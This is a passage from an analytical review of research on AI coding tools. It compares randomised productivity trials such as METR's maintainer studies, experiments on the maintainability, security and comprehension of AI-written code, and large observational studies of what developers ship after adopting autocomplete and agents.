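The models above require an estimate of how much a tool speeds up the work. Randomised trials should be the best source, but their results range from 56% less time per task to 19% more. The trials tested different tools on different people, and most of the tools are now out of date.

The trials' percentages are hard to compare partly because some measure time per task and others count finished tasks. A developer who needs 50% less time per task can finish 100% more tasks, and one who finishes 26% more tasks needs about 21% less time for each.

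### Two timed exercises

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub made Copilot generally available, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Each had to write a small HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages, in JavaScript. The programmers could see the twelve automated tests but not change them, and were timed until their code passed all twelve. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

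The trial randomly assigned 45 of the participants to use Copilot. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

The exercise suited an autocomplete tool well because it was short and self-contained, had a clear finish, and resembled many servers that Copilot had probably learned from. The comparison also leaves out the quarter of participants who never finished. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The result may be correct, but it applies to a narrow kind of work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that 55% was the most repeated productivity figure in the studies it covered, and that every later estimate from a broader population was lower.

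Google researchers Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) wanted a task closer to their engineers' normal work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, they gave 96 engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and told them to build a service that records messages from a product. The engineers had to find their way around unfamiliar code, edit several kinds of file and get the tests to pass. Half of them could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edits code in response to a written instruction.

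The engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is compatible with no effect, although the unadjusted difference was statistically significant. Google was testing its own tools, which the researchers acknowledge as a risk.

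### Copilot in ordinary company work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Management Science*, combined three experiments on a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which developers got access to Copilot first, and everyone continued their normal work.

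Access was assigned at random, but developers chose whether to use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and take-up reached 42.5% only after reminders months later. The experiment ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

Low take-up makes the effect hard to detect. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invited group completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cui and colleagues assume that an invitation made no difference to people who ignored it, so they attribute the whole increase to those who took it up. Take-up over those weeks averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the invited group, implying a gain of about 22% per user (3.9 ÷ 0.18). This is the instrumental-variable method that DeStefano and Timmis used for robots.

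The researchers' preferred analysis gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The estimated gain in pull requests is 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, but only the Microsoft figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. The combined estimate is 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Two standard errors either side gives a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

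Two other calculations in the paper gave lower figures. Including the very noisy results of a fourth experiment, which pointed to a loss, lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Accenture abandoned that experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. A difference-in-differences comparison, which doesn't rely on random assignment alone, gives a gain of only 6%. The three experiments make a gain likely, but its size is uncertain.

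Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, recent hires raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving staff by 8% to 13%. Recent hires were also more likely to adopt Copilot (82% against 72%). The difference in gains per user could be chance, but Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern among freelancers. In the Google trial, senior engineers seemed to gain more, but the evidence was weak.

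*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a smaller workplace trial of Copilot, compared records of engineers' work at a large software company over three weeks with records from the previous six. Copilot made no statistically significant difference to the amount of code they changed, the pull requests they submitted or the time they spent developing. The trial was probably too small and short to detect a modest gain. After exclusions, it had only 35 first-time users and 29 people without the tool, and many spent much of the three weeks on planning, support duty or holiday. About a quarter of the control group reported trying AI tools anyway, and about a quarter of the Copilot group never used them.

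### Experienced maintainers in their own code

Exercises such as Peng's are unlike most real work, and counts of pull requests can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. One participant, who describes the experience on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

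Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the list came before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting up the work afterwards. Every developer was allowed to use AI on some tasks and not on others, so differences in skill mattered less.

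METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available, and used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks. The recorded time included any revisions that a reviewer asked for.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

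Raw averages made AI look worse still, at 34% slower. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 if not. The last term absorbs the difficulty of the task, so β measures the difference between two tasks that the developer expected to be equally long. A β of 0.17 means about 19% more time.

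### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible explanations and checked them against interviews, subsets of the data and 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten.

Three of the five factors concern the code. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and AI slowed them more on tasks they rated as familiar. One said that an agent couldn't do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code, but another, using Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. The projects were also large, and developers said the tools did worse in big files and sometimes changed unrelated code. Much of what the developers knew was not written down, such as the fact that an odd line had to stay because older data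 depended on it.

The fourth explanation is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks checking and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. The last explanation is over-optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so the developers could have avoided a slowdown by ignoring the tools when they didn't help, but they expected the tools to help.

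Rule-breaking is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings in which a coin flip had ruled it out. The result also does not depend on their memory of how long they worked. The length of the recordings gave a 25% slowdown, and the developers' own figures for the same tasks gave 24%.

It is unclear whether the developers needed more practice. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the only one initially reported to have over 50 hours of experience with it was about 25% faster with AI. After METR published the result, a second developer corrected an earlier, lower figure and reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including both reduces the gain for experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

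Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the length of the task, though this could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues describe all their explanations as speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. They also warn against applying the 19% slowdown to other settings, and say their results are consistent with large gains in unfamiliar code or on small new projects, which would include Peng's server.

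### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers in the METR trial completed an average of 15 tasks each, about half of them without AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which was close to their estimate before the trial. Experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers misjudged how AI would affect task times, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

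People can also underestimate the effect. Peng's participants thought Copilot would raise productivity by 35%, which corresponds to about 26% less time, but the measured saving was 56%. Those who had used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute demonstration. This suggests that the users' estimates reflected what they expected of the tool more than what they had noticed while using it.

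Developers have little basis for estimating how much time AI saves them, since they do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken the other way. They may also be judging effort instead of time. Some participants in the METR trial said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% went on using Cursor afterwards. The engineers in Butler's trial came to like the tools much more, although the records of their work showed no clear change and they trusted AI-written code no more than before. Less tiring work is a real benefit, but developers' estimates of hours saved, including those that firms collect in staff surveys, can't substitute for measurements.

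### The late-2025 trial

AI coding tools improved quickly after METR's first trial. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a larger version of the trial with newer tools, including the agents Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recent.

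This time, developers appeared to work faster with AI. The returning developers took 18% less time with it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than these estimates.

The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would not be allowed to use AI on half their tasks, which were chosen by coin toss. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking"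 after getting used to taking an Uber.

These choices lower the measured gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would cut that time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining seven is 17%. The coin flip still ensures a fair comparison for the tasks that enter the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

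Some developers also did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of these. If they mostly gave up on the hard ones, the tasks they did finish were easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents that work in the background also make time per task a much less clear measure than it was when people did one task at a time. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes on one task while the developer fixes something else. Recording all 40 minutes would include time the developer spent on the other work. Recording only the few minutes spent giving instructions would leave out the time lost switching between the two jobs.

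The first trial already had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writing on the forum LessWrong describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The true effect in early 2025 may therefore have been somewhat better than a 19% slowdown. The same participant found it believable that AI had slowed the work down a few months earlier, but much harder to believe that later models would.

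It is unclear how much the missing tasks matter. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found an average time saving of 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. The differences are in the direction expected from METR's explanation, but TFD gave no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the gap larger.

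TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones that had gained most, which gives a time saving of about 20%. This is a rough guess, and TFD deliberately made choices that favour AI. But it can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". Both intervals include a slowdown, so the claim depends on the argument about missing tasks, which is persuasive about the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size.

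METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept random assignment. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Setting everyone the same task would solve both problems but bring back the artificial exercises of the earlier trials.

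Trials of agents are still scarce compared with trials of autocomplete. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) overstates this by describing every earlier study of coding productivity as a study of completion or chat tools. METR's participants used Cursor's agent on more than half of their AI tasks in early 2025. But neither METR trial separates the effect of agents from that of other tools, and neither tested the models of late 2026.

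### Why the results differ

The table gives results in the same unit for the trials that report a percentage. The figures for Cui and colleagues are converted from pull requests to time, assuming that developers worked the same hours and pull requests stayed the same size.

| Trial | Developers and work | Change in time per task | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers writing a small new program | −56% | −89% to −21% |
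| Paradis and colleagues | Google engineers extending unfamiliar code | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Cui and colleagues | Company developers doing their normal jobs | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| Becker and colleagues | Maintainers working on their own large projects | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, late 2025 | Ten of the same maintainers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, late 2025 | New recruits on more varied projects | −4% | −15% to +9% |

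In trials up to early 2025, AI tools helped less when developers knew the code better and the code was larger and older. This is roughly what METR's explanations would predict, since a tool that can supply common solutions helps a lot when developers would otherwise have to look everything up. Developers who already know what to type mostly get more output to check. Microsoft's longer-serving staff also gained less. But the trials differ in many other ways, including their tools, pay and outcome measures.

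*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised, to test how the setting affects the gain from AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the usual spread between individual results. The overall gain was 0.33, or a third of that spread. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero.

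The setting accounted for only about 36% of the variation between results, and the individual figures are uncertain because only three studies were in companies and four in open-source projects. But their direction agrees with the table, and a manager shouldn't expect a laboratory gain to carry over to an established product.

Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled gain barely changed as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and suggested that better models may not drive productivity. This is weak evidence, because a running average that includes all the old studies moves slowly even if the new ones differ. Their search also ended before METR published its second trial, in which the ten returning developers moved from the group with the worst result to one of the better ones.

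### What a task-level trial can measure

A trial such as METR's can show whether AI speeds up tasks that developers had already decided to do, but it leaves out tasks they would take on only with AI. One participant in METR's first trial described making tedious improvements that wouldn't have been worth the trouble by hand. In a trial that measures time, such extras only add to the measured time, though users or colleagues may value them. If developers with agents choose different work, time per task doesn't capture what may be the largest effect on output.

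METR's tasks also excluded reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which take up much of the working week. By Amdahl's law, the percentage of time saved over a whole week is therefore smaller than the percentage saved per task.

The timed exercises provide almost no evidence about quality. The servers written in Peng's trial passed twelve tests and Google's engineers had to get their own tests to pass, but nobody assessed the code further. METR's first trial gives better evidence because the projects had strict reviewers and the recorded time included making the changes reviewers asked for, so submitting careless AI code would have added to a developer's time. These revisions took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the pull requests looked similar in quality. In the later trial, some developers said that the finished work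 did differ, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The headline figure for speed would not capture a gain such as better tests written in the same time.

Cui and colleagues measured quality indirectly, with mixed results. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they looked at after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the share of builds that successfully turned source code into a working program fell by 17%. Developers may have been running builds to check Copilot's suggestions quickly, in which case more failures wouldn't necessarily mean worse finished code.

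None of these trials counted the faults users encountered after release or measured how long another developer took to change the code a few months later.

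## Experiments on the quality of AI-written code

To measure quality, researchers have to examine the code more than the speed trials did, by having someone extend it, attack it or ask its author how it works. Garousi and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and new risks. The results depended partly on how clearly developers specified the task and on their expertise.

### Handing the code to another developer

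The most direct test of maintainability is to give one person's code to someone else and ask for a change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran this test in late 2024 on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new volunteers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it, without AI, to let users also search by cost. Of the 449 people who signed up, 151 submitted working solutions, and 95% of those were professional developers.

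Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The finished programs averaged 8.49 and 8.44, respectively, on CodeHealth, a ten-point score that drops when code contains patterns known to make it hard to change. Tests ran about 70% of the lines in both groups. In the first phase, the median completion time had been 31% shorter with AI, with no detectable disadvantage for the developers who later extended the code.

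The experiment makes a large penalty unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, because 38 minutes is 22% of 173. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase and got 75. With 75, their test had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half the usual spread between individuals) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The timings are also rough, because nearly half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting and the researchers mostly used those people's own estimates of their time.

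Borg and colleagues randomly assigned solutions to the developers who extended them, but did not randomly assign who used AI to write those solutions. Developers who liked AI assistants used them, and this group included more Java beginners than the group that didn't use AI. The researchers adjusted for Java skill in one analysis, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so they all at least steered the tool. The base program had only about 2,500 lines and each copy received a single extension, so the experiment couldn't detect problems that build up over months, such as excess code. The median AI user added fewer lines than the median developer without AI (123 against 166), but four AI users added more than 2,000 each, while nobody without AI added more than 660.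 One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. That program had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase, but the next developer had several times as much code to read.

Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 people did Python exercises. Those with Copilot finished 42% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. Like Peng's trial with the small web server, the experiment provides little evidence about work on a large existing product.

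### Agents building on agents' code

Agents increasingly make the next change too. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a human or an agent wrote the code that an agent starts from. They applied their method, CodeThread, to 1,377 tasks from four public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Each task pairs a real issue from a software project with tests that show whether a change resolves it.

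For each task, the researchers deleted the contents of the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrote the missing code. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the same existing tests as the human original and didn't already resolve the issue. The agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own. The table gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when the agent started from its own code instead of the human code.

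| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse starting from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and better in three. The largest drop was in GLM 4.7's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The FeatBench results are very weak evidence by themselves, because they cover only 16 tasks and a single task changes the score by 6.2 points. The pattern is clearer in the individual attempts. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and 64% of these successes were on human code. On average, success rates were lower on agent code by about 4 points for fixing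 bugs and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted which version would fail, while standard measures of complexity, such as the number of branches or the depth of nesting, did not. Suppose a function looks up a customer's discount. If the customer doesn't exist, the human version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns nothing and carries on. If no existing test covers a missing customer, both versions pass, but a later change that relies on the error will work only with the human version. When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that the human code would be the one to succeed were 1.8 times as high.

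This explains only part of the gap. Together, the factors that Patel and colleagues measured accounted for little of the variation. When they had a language model trace the failures on agent code, it linked only about a fifth of them to a difference in input checks or error handling.

The design also favours human code in one respect, because the people who wrote the follow-up tests were working with the human version. Their tests may rely on conventions in that code that no earlier test had checked. Some of the agents' "differences" could be reasonable choices that the project did not make. They would still cause problems for a team, since the rest of its code depends on the same unwritten conventions. The models may also have seen the human versions in training, because the projects are public.

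Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, guarded against this by including private code. They built six pairs of programs that behaved identically, one clean and one messy. For one pair, agents degraded a private codebase until a checking program flagged 2,825 problems instead of 94, though the code still passed its tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. It succeeded equally often on clean and messy code. On clean code, it processed 7 to 8% less text, which made the agent cheaper to run, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

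Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the checking program, so their finding that clean code didn't raise the success rate is the more credible one, because it goes against the company's interest. Their experiment varied how tidy the code was, not who wrote it, so it doesn't repeat CodeThread. Its result is consistent with CodeThread's finding that the usual tidiness scores are poor predictors of whether an agent's next change will work.

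CodeThread tested models from 2025 and early 2026, most of which now have successors, so the penalty may have shrunk. Its result doesn't contradict the experiment by Borg and colleagues, which was too small to detect a difference of a few points. In that experiment, a developer had also accepted all the code, whereas in CodeThread nobody looked at the agents' code before the next task began.

### Whether developers understand the result

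If people have to correct agents' mistakes, quality also depends on whether those people understand the code. One of Newport's readers, an engineer, could barely explain his own bug fix a week later, which suggests that review alone may not be enough. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students at two American universities.

The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They were randomly assigned to work with either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own code, of which they could see only the snippets included in the questions. They did not know about the questions in advance.

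| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but understood them less well. The largest gap was in recognising lines of code, and it is also the least surprising gap, since people are likely to recognise lines they typed themselves. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closest to what a maintainer does, but Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

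The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects cancelled out. A statistical breakdown suggests that starting from a better game raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These estimates are tentative because students were randomly assigned a tool but not a level of understanding.

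Students who looked at each file before accepting the agent's edits scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically by typing the next request. Each group had only six or seven students, and the students who checked each file already knew more about web programming. The students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less but still preferred the agent.

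An earlier trial looked at learning a new skill instead of understanding one's own program. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

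The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

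Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious or able people may have picked the better approaches.

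Both experiments used small tasks and models that are now old, and they tested people within minutes of finishing. Neither measured defects in later work. Better models might make the problem smaller, because people would have fewer errors to find, or larger, because people would read even less of the code. In practice, most developers would also use the agent that wrote a program to extend it. The results matter most when the agent gets something wrong and a person has to work out why.

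### Security in the laboratory

Ordinary tests are poor at finding security weaknesses because they check what a program does for a normal user, not what an attacker could make it do. A login page can work for every customer and still let an attacker read the whole database.

Early results varied widely with the method of checking. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) recounts a test of GitHub Copilot on a set of prompts called *SecurityEval*, in which an automatic checker found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and people who inspected the same samples found it in 74%. Another study formally checked 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% vulnerable. In a third, researchers attacked 2,500 websites that GPT-4 had written in the language PHP and could exploit at least 11%. A program that does nothing has no weaknesses, so a test also has to check that the code works.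 In 2025, *BaxBench* tested both the security and the function of AI-written backends, the parts of web services that run on the company's own computers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of them working, and the researchers could break into about half of the working programs from each model.

Newer models write far more code that works, but there is less agreement about whether it is safer. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tested more than 100 models over four years. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that the average share of tasks on which the code passes the company's security checks has stayed at 56%, and that models built for coding do no better than general ones. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) shows that GPT-5.5 led eleven new models in the latest round with 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode profits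 from concern about insecure code, but its finding that security has improved less than general ability fits the other evidence.

An agent that can run its code does better, at least on some tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48 programming tasks and repeated each one five times. When the instructions asked only for working code, 94.2% of the programs worked, 87.1% were secure, and 86.7% were both, so about 8% of the working programs had a security weakness. When the instructions also asked for security, the secure share rose to 91.2%, but the working share fell to 88.8%. The share that were both rose only to 87.9%, about three more programs out of 240. The same model scored 93.3% inside SecGent, the tool that the paper proposes. The comparison may favor SecGent, but it suggests that a better checking procedure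 can achieve more than a general request to be careful.

The security of AI-written code also depends on the code around it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on changes to existing projects in C and C++, where a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take control of the program. A change counted as a success if the project still built and a known attack no longer worked. Every agent produced less secure changes when the existing code around the task was insecure. A team with insecure code can therefore expect an agent to add more of it, and insecure patterns are common in public code.

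In the same experiments, a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved the backends that three of the models wrote from scratch. That conflicts with the small net gain for Claude Code. The tasks differed, and the agents may have had more room to improve on the backends.

All these figures compare AI-written code with a standard of security, not with code people wrote for the same tasks. They show that AI tools still produce exploitable code but can't show whether switching to the tools makes a company's software less secure.

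### Consistency and finished work

Claude Code attempted each security task five times, which offers a small test of whether it helps to ask for several versions and keep the best. It produced a working and secure program at least once on 87.5% of the tasks (42 of 48), barely more than the 86.7% success rate for a single try. Trying again would hardly have helped, because Claude Code succeeded almost every time on those 42 tasks and failed all five times on the other six.

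The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Few other tests come as close to measuring design quality, because a result can meet every requirement in the brief and still be worse than the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

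The index covers many kinds of freelance work, so an agent's score may be quite different on software projects alone. Even the best agent fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. A client who can't tell good work from bad, like Babbage's buyers of clover seed, wouldn't know which projects those were.

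## What firms and developers ship after adopting AI tools

Most trials and laboratory tests stop once the code is written. Two large studies from 2026 look at what happens afterward. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton followed 718 firms. Both found that finished work rose much less than the amount of code. Neither study is a randomised trial, so the results depend on the comparison groups the researchers chose.

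### Matching each developer with one from the year before

Demirer and colleagues worked out when each developer started using a tool. For autocomplete, they used records of Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when a subscription included only autocomplete. For agents, they used Microsoft's records and the traces that tools leave in public projects. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they dated adoption from the first time a developer saved a change to such a file.

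They then paired each adopter with someone who had submitted a pull request at the same time one year earlier and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They required a pull request because people often try a new tool during a busy spell, and a comparison with someone idle would attribute the extra activity to the tool. They used the previous year because many people who show no public sign of using AI use it privately. The drawback is that anything else that made activity grow faster in 2025 than in 2024 would count as an effect of the tools.

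The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

| Gain after adoption | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete tools | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |
| All three, added up | about 1,630% | about 180% | about 150% | about 50% | about 30% |

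The bottom row shows the study's main result, a total gain of 180% in commits but only 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The gain in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added too. The bottom-row totals add effects measured on different groups of people in different years, so they describe a developer who uses every kind of tool. Interactive agents alone raised releases by 20%. There is no separate figure for the effect of autonomous agents on releases, which these agents can't publish themselves.

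All the percentages are averages of individual gains, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217% more, which is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter had averaged about 21 and made 62% more, or roughly 13 extra a week. The 62% is probably a better estimate of what full-time staff would gain.

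### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort at 0.25 in their six-stage model. They used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and its gain has to pass through every later stage. The model fits those results well. Given 228% more lines of code, it predicts 9% more releases, and the measured gain was 10%.

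The same formula predicts that a tool that wrote 741% more lines and did nothing else would raise releases by about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so these agents seem to help with later stages too. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, probably because they prepare pull requests themselves. These results suggest the stage that limits output changes as tools take over more stages. But the estimate fits two numbers to five data points and assumes every stage works the same way, and the researchers call the model highly stylised.

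The shrinking percentages could also partly reflect how developers group their work into releases. A team that publishes a new version every second Friday will show no gain in releases however much it adds to each one. The researchers checked that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller commits, but their count of releases doesn't reflect each release's size. They also left out anyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined. Of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis, only 2,800 remained in the release analysis. This excludes people whose first published program was written with an agent, who may be among those who gained most.

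The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code users, about 1% for users of Copilot's interactive agent, and close to zero for Codex users. Different people chose each tool, so these differences may have little to do with the tools themselves.

### Selection and private code

Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI to see how much of the effect came from people adopting tools during a busy spell. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active only briefly. People who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any computer, still made 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is best read as the most that this selection effect could plausibly add. That would be about a fifth of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but nearly two-thirds of the 36% increase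 for autocomplete.

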